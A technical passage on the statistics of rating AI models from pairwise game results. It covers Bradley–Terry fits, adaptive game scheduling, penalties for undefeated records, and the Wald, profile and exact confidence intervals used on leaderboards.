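Plomecka and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Kaggle faced the same choice with more expensive comparisons. By November 2026 their Game Arena dataset contained 147,015 episodes, in which 39 models played ten different games. An episode is usually one complete game.

Their scheduling program treats each game separately and updates its plan about every four minutes:

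1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished episodes, with a penalty that keeps every strength finite.
2. For each pair that has met, it divides the estimated gap by its standard error and converts the result into a confidence $q$ that the order is right. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 2.33 standard errors gives 0.99. The standard error takes account of games against other opponents, so a pair can reach high confidence after few direct games.
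3. If $q$ is at most 0.95, the pair keeps its full target, which in chess is 20 games with each side moving first. Above 0.95, the program keeps only the fraction $1 - \big(20(q - 0.95)\big)^3$ of the target. That is 78% at a confidence of 0.98 and 49% at 0.99, and it falls to zero as $q$ approaches 1.
4. It requests new episodes for pairs that are still below their targets. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and play resumes.

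The rule stops games between two models once it is practically certain which is stronger, even if the size of the lead is still unclear. For example, if the program estimates a gap of 800 points with a standard error of 200, the pair gets no more games, even though the gap could plausibly be 500 points or 1,100.

Across the ten games, pairs within 40 points played 95.6% of their maximum number of episodes, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. In chess, where the maximum is 40 episodes, 15.5% would be about six. Playing every scheduled pair to its maximum would have taken 384,200 episodes and cost about $3.8 million in model fees. The actual cost was about $1.4 million.

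Plomecka and colleagues tested the program on an earlier chess tournament to see what the skipped games would have added. In that tournament, 18 models had played 40 games per pair. They replayed the recorded games in 200 random orders and let the program request them as if they were new. It stopped after an average of 1,462 of the 6,120 games. They compared the resulting ratings with those from the whole tournament, and did the same with ratings from an equal number of games spread evenly over all pairs.

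| Agreement with the complete tournament | Scheduling program | Even spread of games |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Pairs within 40 points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Typical rating error (Elo points) | 36.2 | 34.1 |

The program was better at ordering the models but no better at measuring the gaps between them. Its rule makes this unsurprising, since pairs more than 400 points apart played 2.4 games on average. However, the complete tournament is an imperfect standard. Its two best models were 6.7 points apart, with a 95% interval of −62 to +67.

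Matching models mostly against close opponents can also shift their ratings when one strength per model does not fit every game. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model from the combined ten-game leaderboard and adding it back through the scheduling program. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. The drop was nearly the same when the random results were replaced with their expected values, so chance did not cause it.

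In the chess ratings, the 95% interval is 79 points wide for the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 188 points wide for the bottom model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The intervals widen mostly near the bottom. The 33 models rated above 500 have intervals 66 to 99 points wide, while the four lowest have intervals 150 to 188 points wide. The weakest models have few close opponents, and only three others are within 400 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

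The anchor also contributes to the difference. The published table sets the lowest rating to 0, but the intervals come from resampled fits in which the strengths in ratio form, $\pi_i$, instead add up to 1. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon accounts for about 32% of that total, and the top twelve models for about 92%. The intervals therefore mostly reflect uncertainty about each model's distance from the leaders, which makes the leaders' own intervals narrower. Fixing Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0 in every resampled fit would shrink its interval to zero width, as happened to DeepSeek V3.2 in the earlier tournament, and widen Gemini 4 Carbon's.

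## Penalties and priors that keep estimates finite

An analyst who wants a finite rating for every model, including one that never loses, can add a penalty to the likelihood, which is a term that favours smaller gaps between ratings. If model A beats model B 20–0, any suitable penalty gives a finite gap with A ahead. The size of that gap depends on the penalty chosen, because the games alone set only a lower bound on it.

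### The squared penalty

The most common choice subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared strengths from the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The squared penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes which strengths are plausible before any games. The log density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ is $-\theta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so the penalized estimates are the most probable strengths when each strength has a normal prior with mean 0 and $\sigma^2 = 1/(2\lambda)$.

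Under maximum likelihood, each competitor's actual wins equal its predicted wins. With the penalty, the derivative is zero when actual wins equal predicted wins plus $2\lambda\theta_i$. The penalty pulls every strength towards zero, the average of the pool, and pulls harder the further a strength is from zero.

For two models with a gap of $g$, the strengths settle at $g/2$ and $-g/2$. The 20–0 record then gives

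$$20(1-p) = \lambda g.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, which means a normal prior with variance 1 on each strength, the solution is $g = 2.65$, or 460 Elo points. At that gap the model predicts 1.3 upsets in 20 games, although none occurred.

The result also depends on the anchor. If the analyst fixes B's strength at zero and penalises only A's, the same prior gives 370 points.

### The Jeffreys penalty

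David Firth proposed a different penalty in 1993. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix:

$$\ell(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|I(\theta)|.$$

Here $I(\theta)$ excludes the anchor's row and column. The added term is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior derived from the model itself, so there is no width to choose.

For two models the information is $np(1-p)$, and the penalised log-likelihood becomes, up to a constant,

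$$\left(y+\tfrac12\right)\ln p + \left(n-y+\tfrac12\right)\ln(1-p).$$

With two models, the penalized likelihood equals the likelihood of a record with half a win added to each side. A 20–0 record becomes 20.5–0.5, which gives odds of 41 to 1 and a rating gap of 645 points. In a pool of $d$ models, the penalty acts like $d-1$ imaginary games in total, with the wins in each pair split evenly between the two models. Pairs whose results influence the fit more get a larger share of these games.

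Firth wanted to reduce bias, and the extra half wins cancel the leading term of the upward bias in large gaps. If A's true win rate is 95%, a gap of 511 points, the Jeffreys estimate averages 485 over all possible 20-game records. The estimate with unit-normal priors averages 383.

### Imaginary wins

An analyst can also add the imaginary wins directly, giving each side of every pair $\varepsilon$ extra wins. A 20–0 record then gives

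$$g = \ln\frac{20+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

Adding $\varepsilon$ wins to each side of every pair pulls each pair towards an even record. With two models and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is identical to the Jeffreys penalty, but the two methods differ in larger pools. If a third model joins without having played any games, its imaginary games against A and B reduce the gap between A and B from 645 points to 554. A squared penalty centred on zero avoids this because a model without games stays at zero and doesn't affect the other ratings.

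### One record, five answers

| Method | Gap from 20–0 (Elo points) | Upsets predicted in 20 games | Gap from 19–1 (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite | 0 | 511 |
| Unit-normal prior on each strength ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 460 | 1.3 | 374 |
| Jeffreys penalty | 645 | 0.48 | 446 |
| Squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1,014 | 0.06 | 506 |
| Imaginary win of $10^{-8}$ per side | 3,720 | 0.00000001 | 511 |

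A single upset narrows the disagreement to 137 points. Without one, the finite answers run from 460 to 3,720.

Dividing the squared-penalty equation by 20, the number of games, shows that the estimate depends only on the ratio of $\lambda$ to the number of games. A penalty ten times lighter therefore has the same effect as ten times as many straight wins. After 20 straight wins, changing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.05 moves the estimate as far as another 180 wins would.

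The order of the models is safer. In a round robin where every pair plays equally often, the fit with a squared penalty ranks models by their number of wins, exactly as the unpenalised fit does. With unequal schedules the two can disagree. Under a very heavy penalty all fitted probabilities are close to one half, and the strength of a model becomes

$$\theta_i \approx \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{4\lambda},$$

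whoever its opponents were.

A penalty can also rank models that the results leave unordered. In the earlier five-model example, the likelihood does not determine the gap between D and E, but unit-normal priors place E about 75 points above D because E lost only one game and D lost three.

### What the Jeffreys penalty guarantees

Researchers had long observed that Firth's method seemed always to give finite estimates, and Kosmidis and Firth proved in 2020 that it does for every logistic regression with linearly independent columns. The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition when one rating is fixed as an anchor and the games connect the whole pool. The proof also covers any positive multiple of $\ln|I(\theta)|$, not just one half.

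For pairwise comparisons, the determinant is a sum over all the ways of linking the models with $d-1$ pairs and no loops, where each term is the product of $n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ over its links. If the ratings of one group of models move infinitely far above the rest, every such set of links still includes at least one pair with a model from each side. For that pair $p(1-p)$ falls to zero, so the determinant does too, and its logarithm falls without limit. The likelihood cannot offset this, because it never exceeds 1.

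The same sum is largest when every $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, which happens when all the models are equally strong. Kosmidis and Firth show that a heavier penalty of this kind moves the fitted probabilities as a whole closer to one half, as measured by the determinant. The rating gap between two particular models can still occasionally grow, so they describe the penalised estimates as "only typically, rather than always" smaller than the unpenalised ones.

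Shrinkage also makes the estimates look more precise, even though the analyst has collected no more data. Kosmidis and Firth measure overall variance by the determinant of the inverse information matrix, which is always smaller at the Jeffreys estimates than at the maximum-likelihood estimates.

For very large gaps, the intervals never contain the true value. Twenty games can produce only 21 win–loss records, and so 21 estimates, each with a finite standard error. The largest estimate, from a 20–0 record, is 645 points. Adding 1.96 standard errors gives an upper limit of about 1,144, and every other record gives a smaller upper limit. If the true gap is 1,200 points, the nominal 95% interval therefore misses it in every experiment. Kosmidis and Firth point out that raising the confidence level doesn't help, since some larger gap will always fall outside every possible interval. Intervals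 made up of all the values that the penalised likelihood does not reject have the same problem.

The estimate itself has a ceiling for the same reason. When the true win rate is 99%, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points, the Jeffreys estimate from 20 games averages only 607 and cannot exceed 645, whatever the record. Firth's correction works well when upsets are reasonably likely, but it cannot recover a gap that is too large to measure with the number of games played.

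### Learning the width of the prior

No single width for a normal prior suits every task. A variance of 1 on the log-odds scale corresponds to a standard deviation of 174 Elo points. Plomecka and colleagues published ratings whose standard deviation across models is about 406 points in chess and 85 in poker. The same prior is therefore less than half as wide as the spread of the chess ratings and about twice as wide as the spread of the poker ratings.

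A hierarchical prior treats the width as one more unknown and estimates it together with the strengths. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, describe one such model, which they take from earlier work on comparing classification algorithms:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma), \qquad \sigma \sim \text{LogNormal}(0, 0.5).$$

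The second distribution has a median of 1 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.38 and 2.66, or 65 to 463 Elo points. The wider the gaps elsewhere in the pool, the larger $\sigma$ becomes and the weaker the pull on a model that has won every game. Grishina and colleagues use the Bayesian version to measure uncertainty, and finite estimates are a by-product.

I think estimating the prior's width, $\sigma$, from the data is the most sensible default for a leaderboard with dozens of models, because the other models' results are evidence of how large rating gaps in that game tend to be. With only two models and one 20–0 record, there is almost no evidence about $\sigma$, so the estimate depends mostly on the distribution the analyst chose for $\sigma$. Even in a large pool, a newly released model may be further ahead than any of the gaps used to estimate $\sigma$.

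### Settings in recent evaluations

Plomecka and colleagues use a different penalty setting for each of three tasks in one paper. They say they use the unit-normal prior in their scheduling program so that the calculation works even when results are completely separated or the pool is disconnected. The penalty suits this task because scheduling depends on which model is stronger, and for an isolated 20–0 record the prior gives 99.98% confidence that the winner is. The unpenalised routine described earlier, stopped after twenty steps, would have given 50.1%, because its standard error had grown to about 9,000 log-odds units, far more than the estimated gap of 21.

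The published leaderboard adds $10^{-8}$ imaginary wins per side to prevent division by zero "without materially affecting fitted strengths". That holds when the results alone determine finite strengths, but otherwise the $10^{-8}$ determines the rating. If a newcomer to the 39-model pool lost all of 200 games to opponents who were all equally strong, it would be rated about 3,500 points below them. It would also become the new anchor, which would raise every other model's rating.

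The imaginary wins also have more relative weight on the paper's combined leaderboard than on its chess leaderboard. The combined leaderboard weights each result by one over the number of results in that game, which is 1/8,838 for chess, but keeps the imaginary wins at $10^{-8}$. An isolated 20–0 chess record would give about 2,140 points on the combined leaderboard and 3,720 on the chess leaderboard.

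The third setting is used for their skill profiles, charts that combine a model's results with expert ratings of what each game demands. This fit averages the log-likelihood over all results but does not divide the penalty, $10^{-5}$ times the sum of squared Elo ratings, by the number of results. For chess, the penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with a standard deviation of only 2.4 Elo points. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty dominates but do not explain why they chose $10^{-5}$. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings in each game ranges from 0.6 to 9.9 points, compared with 317 to 1,648 on the leaderboards, and the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings is between 0.93 and 0.98. The charts do not show this compression because the final step rescales each skill to run from 0 to 1.

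*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rates ten models on 18 competitive social games and reports a squared penalty with $C = 0.1$, without giving a reason for the value. In widely used regression software, $C$ multiplies the log-likelihood while the penalty stays at half the sum of squares, so a small $C$ means a heavy penalty. If the data columns contain ±1, this setting equals $\lambda = 5$, and a 20–0 record gives a gap of 181 points. Some leaderboard code uses ±$\ln 10$ instead, which makes the penalty about 5.3 times lighter and widens the gap to 377 points. The value of $C$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the columns are scaled.

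The penalty also shrinks the gaps between ratings less when there is more data. In the two-player games, each pair of models met six times per game. For models of similar strength, the penalty would shrink the gaps in one of these games by about 40% under the first coding and 11% under the second. In the fit to all 18 games, with about 3,700 outcomes per model, it shrinks them by 1% or less. He and colleagues note that ratings for single games stay closer to the average of 1000. A narrow spread of ratings in one game may therefore reflect the penalty as well as similar skill.

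*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), which estimates human preference ratings from the verdicts of AI judges, uses the lightest squared penalty in this group, $\lambda = 0.01$. Kargi and Salinas do not explain why they chose this value, but with roughly 900 appearances per model, the penalty changes gaps between similar models by only about one part in ten thousand.

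Their main proposal has more effect on one-sided records. An AI judge scores both answers, and Kargi and Salinas convert the difference between the scores into a win probability instead of recording a full win. Each comparison then gives a fraction of a win to both sides, so in a connected pool every estimate is finite even without a penalty. Unlike a penalty, these fractions contain information from the comparison. They bring the ratings closer to human ones, with an average error as low as 17.9 points on models left out of the calibration. With full wins and losses, the average error ranged from 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. But few sources of results offer such scores. A chess result, for example, doesn't record how close the game was.

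*AmbiHTMLBench* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models rebuild documents as web pages, also fits fractional outcomes, which come from a panel of five AI judges. The average predicted preference for the ten models on its leaderboard ranges from 24% to 72%. With records that balanced and 10,000 comparisons, any of the lighter penalties would barely change the ratings.

### When to report the penalised number

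The case for penalties is strongest when the purpose is prediction. A common way to score a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, where lower is better. Suppose A has won 20–0 and its true win rate is 95%. Forecasting with the true rate would give the best possible average, 0.199 per future game. The unit-normal priors come close at 0.201, as does the Jeffreys penalty at 0.210. The imaginary wins of $10^{-8}$ average 1.07, and the unpenalised fit's score becomes infinite the first time A loses.

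No penalty is best for every true win rate. If A's true win rate is 99.9%, the unit-normal priors average 0.071 and the squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ averages 0.009. Kosmidis and Firth mention that analysts can tune the multiple of $\ln|I(\theta)|$ to improve predicted probabilities. On a leaderboard, that would mean holding back some results and choosing the penalty that predicts them best. If a scheduler had chosen the games, however, the held-back ones would mostly be between close opponents.

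The objection to penalised estimates is that readers will misinterpret them. Someone who sees a 645-point lead will assume that it was measured from the games, when the results are evidence only that A wins nearly always. In a claim about how far ahead a model is, the accurate way to describe a sweep is "unbounded above", and the penalised figure should appear beside that description with the penalty named. The penalised figure is better for scheduling games or forecasting results.

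An analyst can find the affected gaps by refitting with the penalty ten and a hundred times lighter:

| Squared penalty $\lambda$ | Gap from 20–0 (Elo points) | Gap from 19–1 (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 460 | 374 |
| 0.05 | 778 | 487 |
| 0.005 | 1,117 | 509 |

The 19–1 gap settles near its maximum-likelihood value of 511. The 20–0 gap keeps growing by more than 300 points each time, and with imaginary wins it would grow by 400. A gap that keeps growing like this has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

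## Confidence intervals computed from the likelihood

A confidence interval can show which rating gaps a 20–0 record rules out, without adding a penalty term to the likelihood. The standard formula fails for such a record and is already unreliable at 19–1. The better methods all use the same likelihood but give different limits.

### The Wald interval

Most software goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives the Wald interval. For two models with $y$ wins and $n-y$ losses it is

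$$\ln\frac{y}{n-y} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{y}+\frac{1}{n-y}}.$$

At 19–1 this is 511 ± 349 Elo points, or 162 to 861.

In a larger pool, let $V$ be the inverse of the information matrix after the anchor's row and column are removed. The variance of the gap between $i$ and $j$ is $V_{ii}+V_{jj}-2V_{ij}$. The errors in two ratings are usually correlated, which makes $V_{ij}$ nonzero, so a reader can't calculate the interval for a gap from two published error bars.

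The Wald interval treats the log-likelihood as a parabola, equally steep on both sides of its peak. After a one-sided record, the log-likelihood actually falls much faster toward small gaps than toward large ones. For the 19–1 record, the Wald interval runs from 162 to 861 points. The record is 36 times less probable at a gap of 162 points than at the best estimate, but only 3 times less probable at 861. The interval therefore includes small gaps that fit the results badly and leaves out large ones that fit them fairly well.

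The interval also depends on the scale used to compute it. The interval from 162 to 861 points converts to win rates of 72% to 99.3%. Applying the same method directly to the win rate gives 85% to 105%.

### When a better record gives a weaker test

The Wald test has a related problem. Its statistic is the gap divided by the gap's standard error. The table compares this statistic with those from two other tests of whether two models are equally strong, and with an exact binomial calculation. For all three tests, values beyond 1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

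| Record | Wald | Score | Likelihood ratio (square root) | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–3 | 2.77 | 3.13 | 3.29 | 0.0026 |
| 18–2 | 2.95 | 3.58 | 3.84 | 0.00040 |
| 19–1 | 2.87 | 4.02 | 4.45 | 0.000040 |
| 20–0 | None | 4.47 | 5.27 | 0.0000019 |

The 19–1 record is stronger evidence than 18–2, but its Wald statistic is lower. Statisticians call this the Hauck–Donner effect, described in 1977.

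This happens because the software calculates the standard error at the estimated gap. Between 18–2 and 19–1, the gap grows by 34% and its standard error by 38%. For a gap $\theta$, win rate $p$ and $n$ games, the statistic is $\theta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, and for large gaps the square root shrinks faster than $\theta$ grows. The statistic peaks at $\theta \approx 2.40$, or 417 points. This is also the best step length in a chain of opponents, because both are found by maximizing $\theta^2 p(1-p)$. For an isolated pair, the statistic therefore starts to fall at a win rate of about 92%, regardless of the number of games.

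The Wald statistic for a match of $n$ games never exceeds $0.663\sqrt{n}$. It therefore can't reach 1.96 in eight games or fewer, whatever the record, even though two equal models would produce an 8–0 sweep in either direction less than 1% of the time. Longer matches have the same problem at higher values of the statistic. A 99–1 record has a Wald statistic of 4.57, slightly below the 4.59 of a 74–26 record.

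Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, worked through the original 1977 example of this effect, which has two groups of 100 trials. One group has 25 successes, and the number in the other varies. In Bradley–Terry terms, models A and B each play 100 games against the same opponent, B wins 25, and the log odds ratio is the gap between A and B. The Wald statistic for this gap rises until A has 91 wins, then falls. At 99 wins it is 5.52, about the same as at 65.

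Yee proves that the effect needs a log odds ratio above 2 in such a table, which is 347 Elo points. Let $\beta$ be the estimated gap, $p_A$ the share of games A wins, and $s$ the share of the gap's variance that comes from A's record. With B's record held fixed, the Wald statistic falls as A improves only if

$$\beta\left(p_A - \tfrac12\right)s > 1.$$

Since $p_A - \tfrac12$ is less than $\tfrac12$ and $s$ is at most 1, $\beta$ must exceed 2. For an isolated pair, $s = 1$ and $p_A$ depends on $\beta$, so $\beta$ must exceed 2.40.

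The same inequality shows which extra games would help. Multiplying both models' number of games by the same factor changes nothing, as Yee notes, because $s$ stays the same. Giving A more games lowers $s$, because A's record then contributes less of the variance. But with A at 99% and B at 25%, A would need about 34 times as many games as B before the effect disappeared.

The score test and the likelihood-ratio test are immune. The score test compares A's wins with the number expected from two equal models, and divides the difference by the standard deviation under equality:

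$$\frac{y-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}.$$

In the score statistic for a gap of zero, only the numerator depends on the record, so each extra win raises the statistic by the same amount. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the highest log-likelihood and the log-likelihood at a gap of zero. Yee shows that in the two-group table the likelihood-ratio statistic is a convex function of the number of successes, so it keeps rising as the record moves away from equality.

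Comparing the tests can also warn of the effect. For models with one unknown, Yee proves that the squared Wald statistic is less than about three fifths of the likelihood-ratio statistic whenever the effect is present. The ratio is 0.71 at 17–3, 0.59 at 18–2 and 0.42 at 19–1. The 18–2 record is below the threshold but doesn't show the effect, so a low ratio is a reason to check rather than proof.

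A penalty can remove the effect, but only if it is heavy enough. With the unit-normal priors that Plomecka and colleagues use in their scheduling program, the ratio of gap to standard error for the four records is 2.77, 3.07, 3.31 and 3.49, which is the right order. With the Jeffreys penalty, the ratio still falls from 2.95 at 19–1 to 2.53 at 20–0. With the light squared penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, it is only 1.52 at 20–0, so an isolated record of that kind would not count as a significant difference. A penalty light enough to have little effect on most ratings can therefore make this test useless for a model that never loses.

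### Robust standard errors

Analysts who doubt the model's assumptions often switch to a robust standard error, also called a sandwich estimator because of the form of its formula:

$$I^{-1} J\, I^{-1}.$$

$I$ is the information, as before. For independent games, $J$ is the sum of the squared differences between each result and its predicted probability, so the formula uses the observed errors instead of the model's predicted variance.

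For an isolated pair, the robust (sandwich) and model-based standard errors are identical. At 19–1, the squared errors sum to $19 \times 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.95$, and the information is $20 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.95$. The robust standard error is therefore also 178 points, and the Wald statistic stays at 2.87. Yee notes that his method for detecting the Hauck–Donner effect extends to sandwich estimators.

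A clustered standard error adds up the errors within each group of related games before squaring them, because games in a group, such as those that repeat an opening, may not be independent. Suppose the 20 games used five openings, four games each. With a single loss, the clustered standard error is 164 points, which is smaller than the unclustered one. A single upset is not enough to tell whether upsets come in groups, so the correction doesn't widen the interval here. The correction is useful when a record has many upsets spread over many groups.

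Robust standard errors are misleading when one side wins every game. If the routine described earlier stops after twenty steps on a 20–0 record, the ordinary standard error is so large that it at least shows the estimate is unreliable. The robust standard error is only 39 points, because every result matches its prediction almost perfectly. The software would print an interval of 3,607 to 3,759, but ten more steps would move the whole interval up by 1,737 points.

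### The profile-likelihood interval

A profile-likelihood interval uses the curve itself instead of a parabola. For two models the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the highest value of the log-likelihood, $\ell_{\max}$.
2. For each candidate gap $g$, calculate $2(\ell_{\max} - \ell(g))$, the likelihood-ratio statistic for that gap.
3. Keep every $g$ for which the result is at most 3.84, which is 1.96 squared.

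At 19–1, $\ell_{\max}$ is −3.97, so the interval contains every gap with a log-likelihood of at least −5.89. It runs from 238 to 1,013 points. Both ends are higher than the Wald interval's, and the interval extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it. Converting the ends to win rates gives 79.8% and 99.7%, the same limits as applying the method directly to the win rate.

The same method works for a sweep. The log-likelihood of a 20–0 result approaches zero as the gap grows, so $\ell_{\max}$ is zero and the interval contains every gap with $20\ln p \ge -1.92$. These are the gaps with a win rate of at least 90.8%, so the interval starts at 399 points and has no upper limit.

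The same construction works with other tests. A score interval contains the gaps that the score test does not reject, with the expected wins and their standard deviation recalculated at each gap. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities. It contains a gap if, at that gap, the probability of a record at least as good as A's and the probability of one at least as bad are both at least 2.5%.

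| Record | Wald | Score | Profile | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–3 | 88 to 515 | 100 to 503 | 112 to 554 | 86 to 592 |
| 18–2 | 128 to 635 | 146 to 617 | 166 to 701 | 133 to 761 |
| 19–1 | 162 to 861 | 204 to 819 | 238 to 1,013 | 192 to 1,159 |
| 20–0 | None | At least 287 | At least 399 | At least 277 |

The lower limits for a sweep differ by more than 120 points, and the profile limit is too high. If the true gap were just under 399 points, A would sweep 20 games almost 15% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true gap. The cutoff of 3.84 comes from large-sample theory, in which the estimate can fall on either side of the true value. That approximation is poor for a sweep because a sweep is the most extreme possible result.

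If the analyst decided before the games to report only a lower limit, the exact one-sided method applies. Solving $p^{20} = 0.05$ gives a gap of at least 317 points. Switching to this method only after seeing a sweep would raise the overall error rate above 5%, so in that case the two-sided limit of 277 points is the safe one.

The one-sided formula also gives the number of straight wins needed to claim that a rating gap is at least a given size. Claiming a gap of at least 400 points requires 32 straight wins, 800 points requires 302, and 1,200 points requires 2,998.

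### How often the intervals contain the true gap

Twenty games can produce only 21 possible records, so coverage can be calculated exactly instead of simulated. The table gives the chance that each 95% interval contains the true gap. A sweep counts as a failure for the Wald method because the method gives no interval in that case.

| True win rate | Wald | Score | Profile | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
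| 90% | 83.5% | 95.7% | 86.7% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 62.6% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 99% | 16.5% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

If the enormous interval that software prints for a sweep counts as a success, the coverage figures in the Wald column become 95.7%, 98.4% and 98.3%. At a true win rate of 99%, however, most of those successes are intervals that exclude nothing. Coverage alone is therefore a poor way to compare methods on one-sided records, and a comparison should also include the number of informative intervals.

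Coverage jumps whenever the true gap crosses the end of some record's interval. At a 90% win rate, the true gap is 382 points, just below the profile interval's lower limit of 399 for a sweep, so the interval misses it after every sweep. At a 95% win rate, the score interval for a 17–3 record ends at 503 points, just below the true gap of 511. Only the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every gap, but its intervals are wider.

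In 2002, Heinze and Schemper proposed profiling the likelihood with the Jeffreys penalty included. This gives a sweep an upper limit as well as a lower one, but the intervals have the coverage problem that Kosmidis and Firth identified. For an isolated pair with almost no upsets, the exact interval is best. Profiling extends easily to a pool of models, but the exact interval does not, because the probability of a record then depends on the unknown strengths of all the other models.

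### Profiling in a larger pool

To profile the gap between A and B in a pool, the analyst fixes it at $g$ and refits everything else:

1. Fit all strengths freely and record $\ell_{\max}$.
2. Set A's strength equal to B's plus $g$, and find the strengths of B and the other models that make the results most probable. In regression software, this means adding A's column to B's and supplying $g$ as a fixed offset in A's games.
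3. Compare the log-likelihood of the refit with $\ell_{\max}$, using the same cutoff of 3.84.
4. Move $g$ outwards until the statistic crosses the cutoff on each side. If it levels off below the cutoff, the interval has no limit on that side.

Refitting matters because the other models' strengths can change to fit a different gap. Holding them at their original estimates would make the interval too narrow.

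Suppose A beats B 20–0, A beats a third model C 15–5, and C beats B 15–5. Because B has beaten C and C has beaten A, the estimated gap between A and B is finite, at 493 points. The profile interval runs from 303 to 729 points, and the Wald interval from 283 to 704. The 20 games between A and B would not give the gap an upper limit on their own. The limit comes from the 40 games against C, 10 of which were upsets, and it depends on the assumption that a single strength per model describes all three pairings.

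A full table of profile intervals for 39 models covers 741 pairs and, at about 20 refits per pair, takes about 15,000 fits. This is manageable because each fit is small and can start from the previous solution. When some estimated gaps are infinite, $\ell_{\max}$ is the limit that the log-likelihood approaches. Butler and Whelan's procedure gives this limit, because games across infinite gaps contribute nothing to it.

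### What large-sample theory promises

Wald intervals rely on a central limit theorem, which states that the estimation error approaches a normal distribution as the data grow. In a fixed pool, the data grow as every pair that meets plays more games. Researchers have recently studied what happens when the pool itself grows, even if each pair meets only once.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, studied pools in which chance decides which pairs meet. Every pair has the same probability of being chosen, and each chosen pair plays the same number of games. They proved that, with the average strength fixed at zero, the error in a model's strength becomes normal with standard error

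$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}.$$

This counts only the information from the model's own games. In a large, well-mixed pool, the errors in its opponents' strengths average out. For 39 equally strong models in a round robin, the formula overstates the standard error of a gap by 1.3%. The formula is unreliable when a chain of games connects the pool. For the three-step chain described earlier, whose ends were 1,145 points apart, it would give a standard error of 82 points for the whole gap instead of 100, because it ignores the middle link.

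Han and colleagues removed the assumption of random pairing in October 2026. Their theorem covers any fixed schedule that connects the pool strongly enough. In the theorem, the variance of the estimated rating gap between two models equals the electrical resistance between them in a network where every pair that meets is joined by a wire whose conductance is the information $n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$.

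In the three-model example, the direct games between A and B alone would estimate their rating difference with a variance of 0.96, which is high because the fit predicts few upsets in those games. The indirect comparison through C provides more information. Its variance is 0.64, the sum of 0.32 for A against C and 0.32 for C against B. Adding the inverses of the direct and indirect variances and inverting the sum gives a combined variance of 0.38. Its square root is the standard error, 0.62 log-odds units or 107 Elo points.

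The theorem also requires $\lambda_2^2 R$ to grow faster than $(\ln d)^4$, where $d$ is the number of models, $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix (not divided by the number of comparisons), and $R$ is the resistance between the pair. This ensures that random error is large compared with bias, so the interval is centred in the right place.

Han and colleagues give an example in which bias matters even though no pairing is one-sided. Two models each play $L$ games against each of $N$ others, and the others never play one another. One of the two wins two thirds of its games and the other wins one third. The estimated gap between them has a standard error of about $3/\sqrt{NL}$ and an upward bias of about $3/(4L)$, so adding opponents reduces the standard error but not the bias. With 20 games per pairing and 320 opponents, both are about 6.5 Elo points, and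 the coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls to roughly 83%. An evaluation that compares every new model with the same two reference models has this structure.

### Theory and 99% win rates

Gao and colleagues assume, as Han and colleagues do, that the widest gap in the pool stays below a fixed limit. They say this simplifies the analysis because it keeps every win probability away from 0 and 1. Han and colleagues say the widest gap could be allowed to grow slowly, but do not work this out.

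A particular leaderboard always has some widest gap, so it cannot violate the assumption outright, but its pool may be too small for the theorem to be accurate. The error limits of Han and colleagues have two parts, one multiplied by the odds across the widest gap and the other by the square root of those odds. The odds are at least 99 to 1 if one model beats another 99% of the time, and about 13,000 to 1 for the chess ratings of Plomecka and colleagues. The limits are worst-case and actual errors may be much smaller, but limits this loose give little support to a reported interval.

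The simulations don't settle the matter either. Gao and colleagues drew strengths from a range of 2 log-odds units, so no true win rate exceeded about 88%. The errors matched a normal distribution well from 500 competitors upwards, when each played about 240 opponents once. Han and colleagues used a range of 3 units, which allows win rates up to about 95%, and recorded the largest error over all pairs in the pool. That error averaged 709 Elo points with 2,048 competitors, each playing about 34 opponents once, and 401 points with 16,384 competitors, each playing about 96 opponents once. The largest error among millions of pairs is a severe test, but these results show how slowly the errors can shrink.

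For a single pair, a more useful guide is the older rule of thumb, mentioned by Yee, that a normal approximation to the binomial needs $n\,p(1-p) > 10$. The left side is the information about the rating gap. In a one-sided record it is close to the expected number of upsets, so the condition requires ten or eleven of them. That takes 112 games at a 90% win rate, 211 at 95% and 1,011 at 99%.

| Record | Wald interval (Elo points) | Profile interval (Elo points) |
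|---|---|---|
| 99–1 | 456 to 1,140 | 538 to 1,297 |
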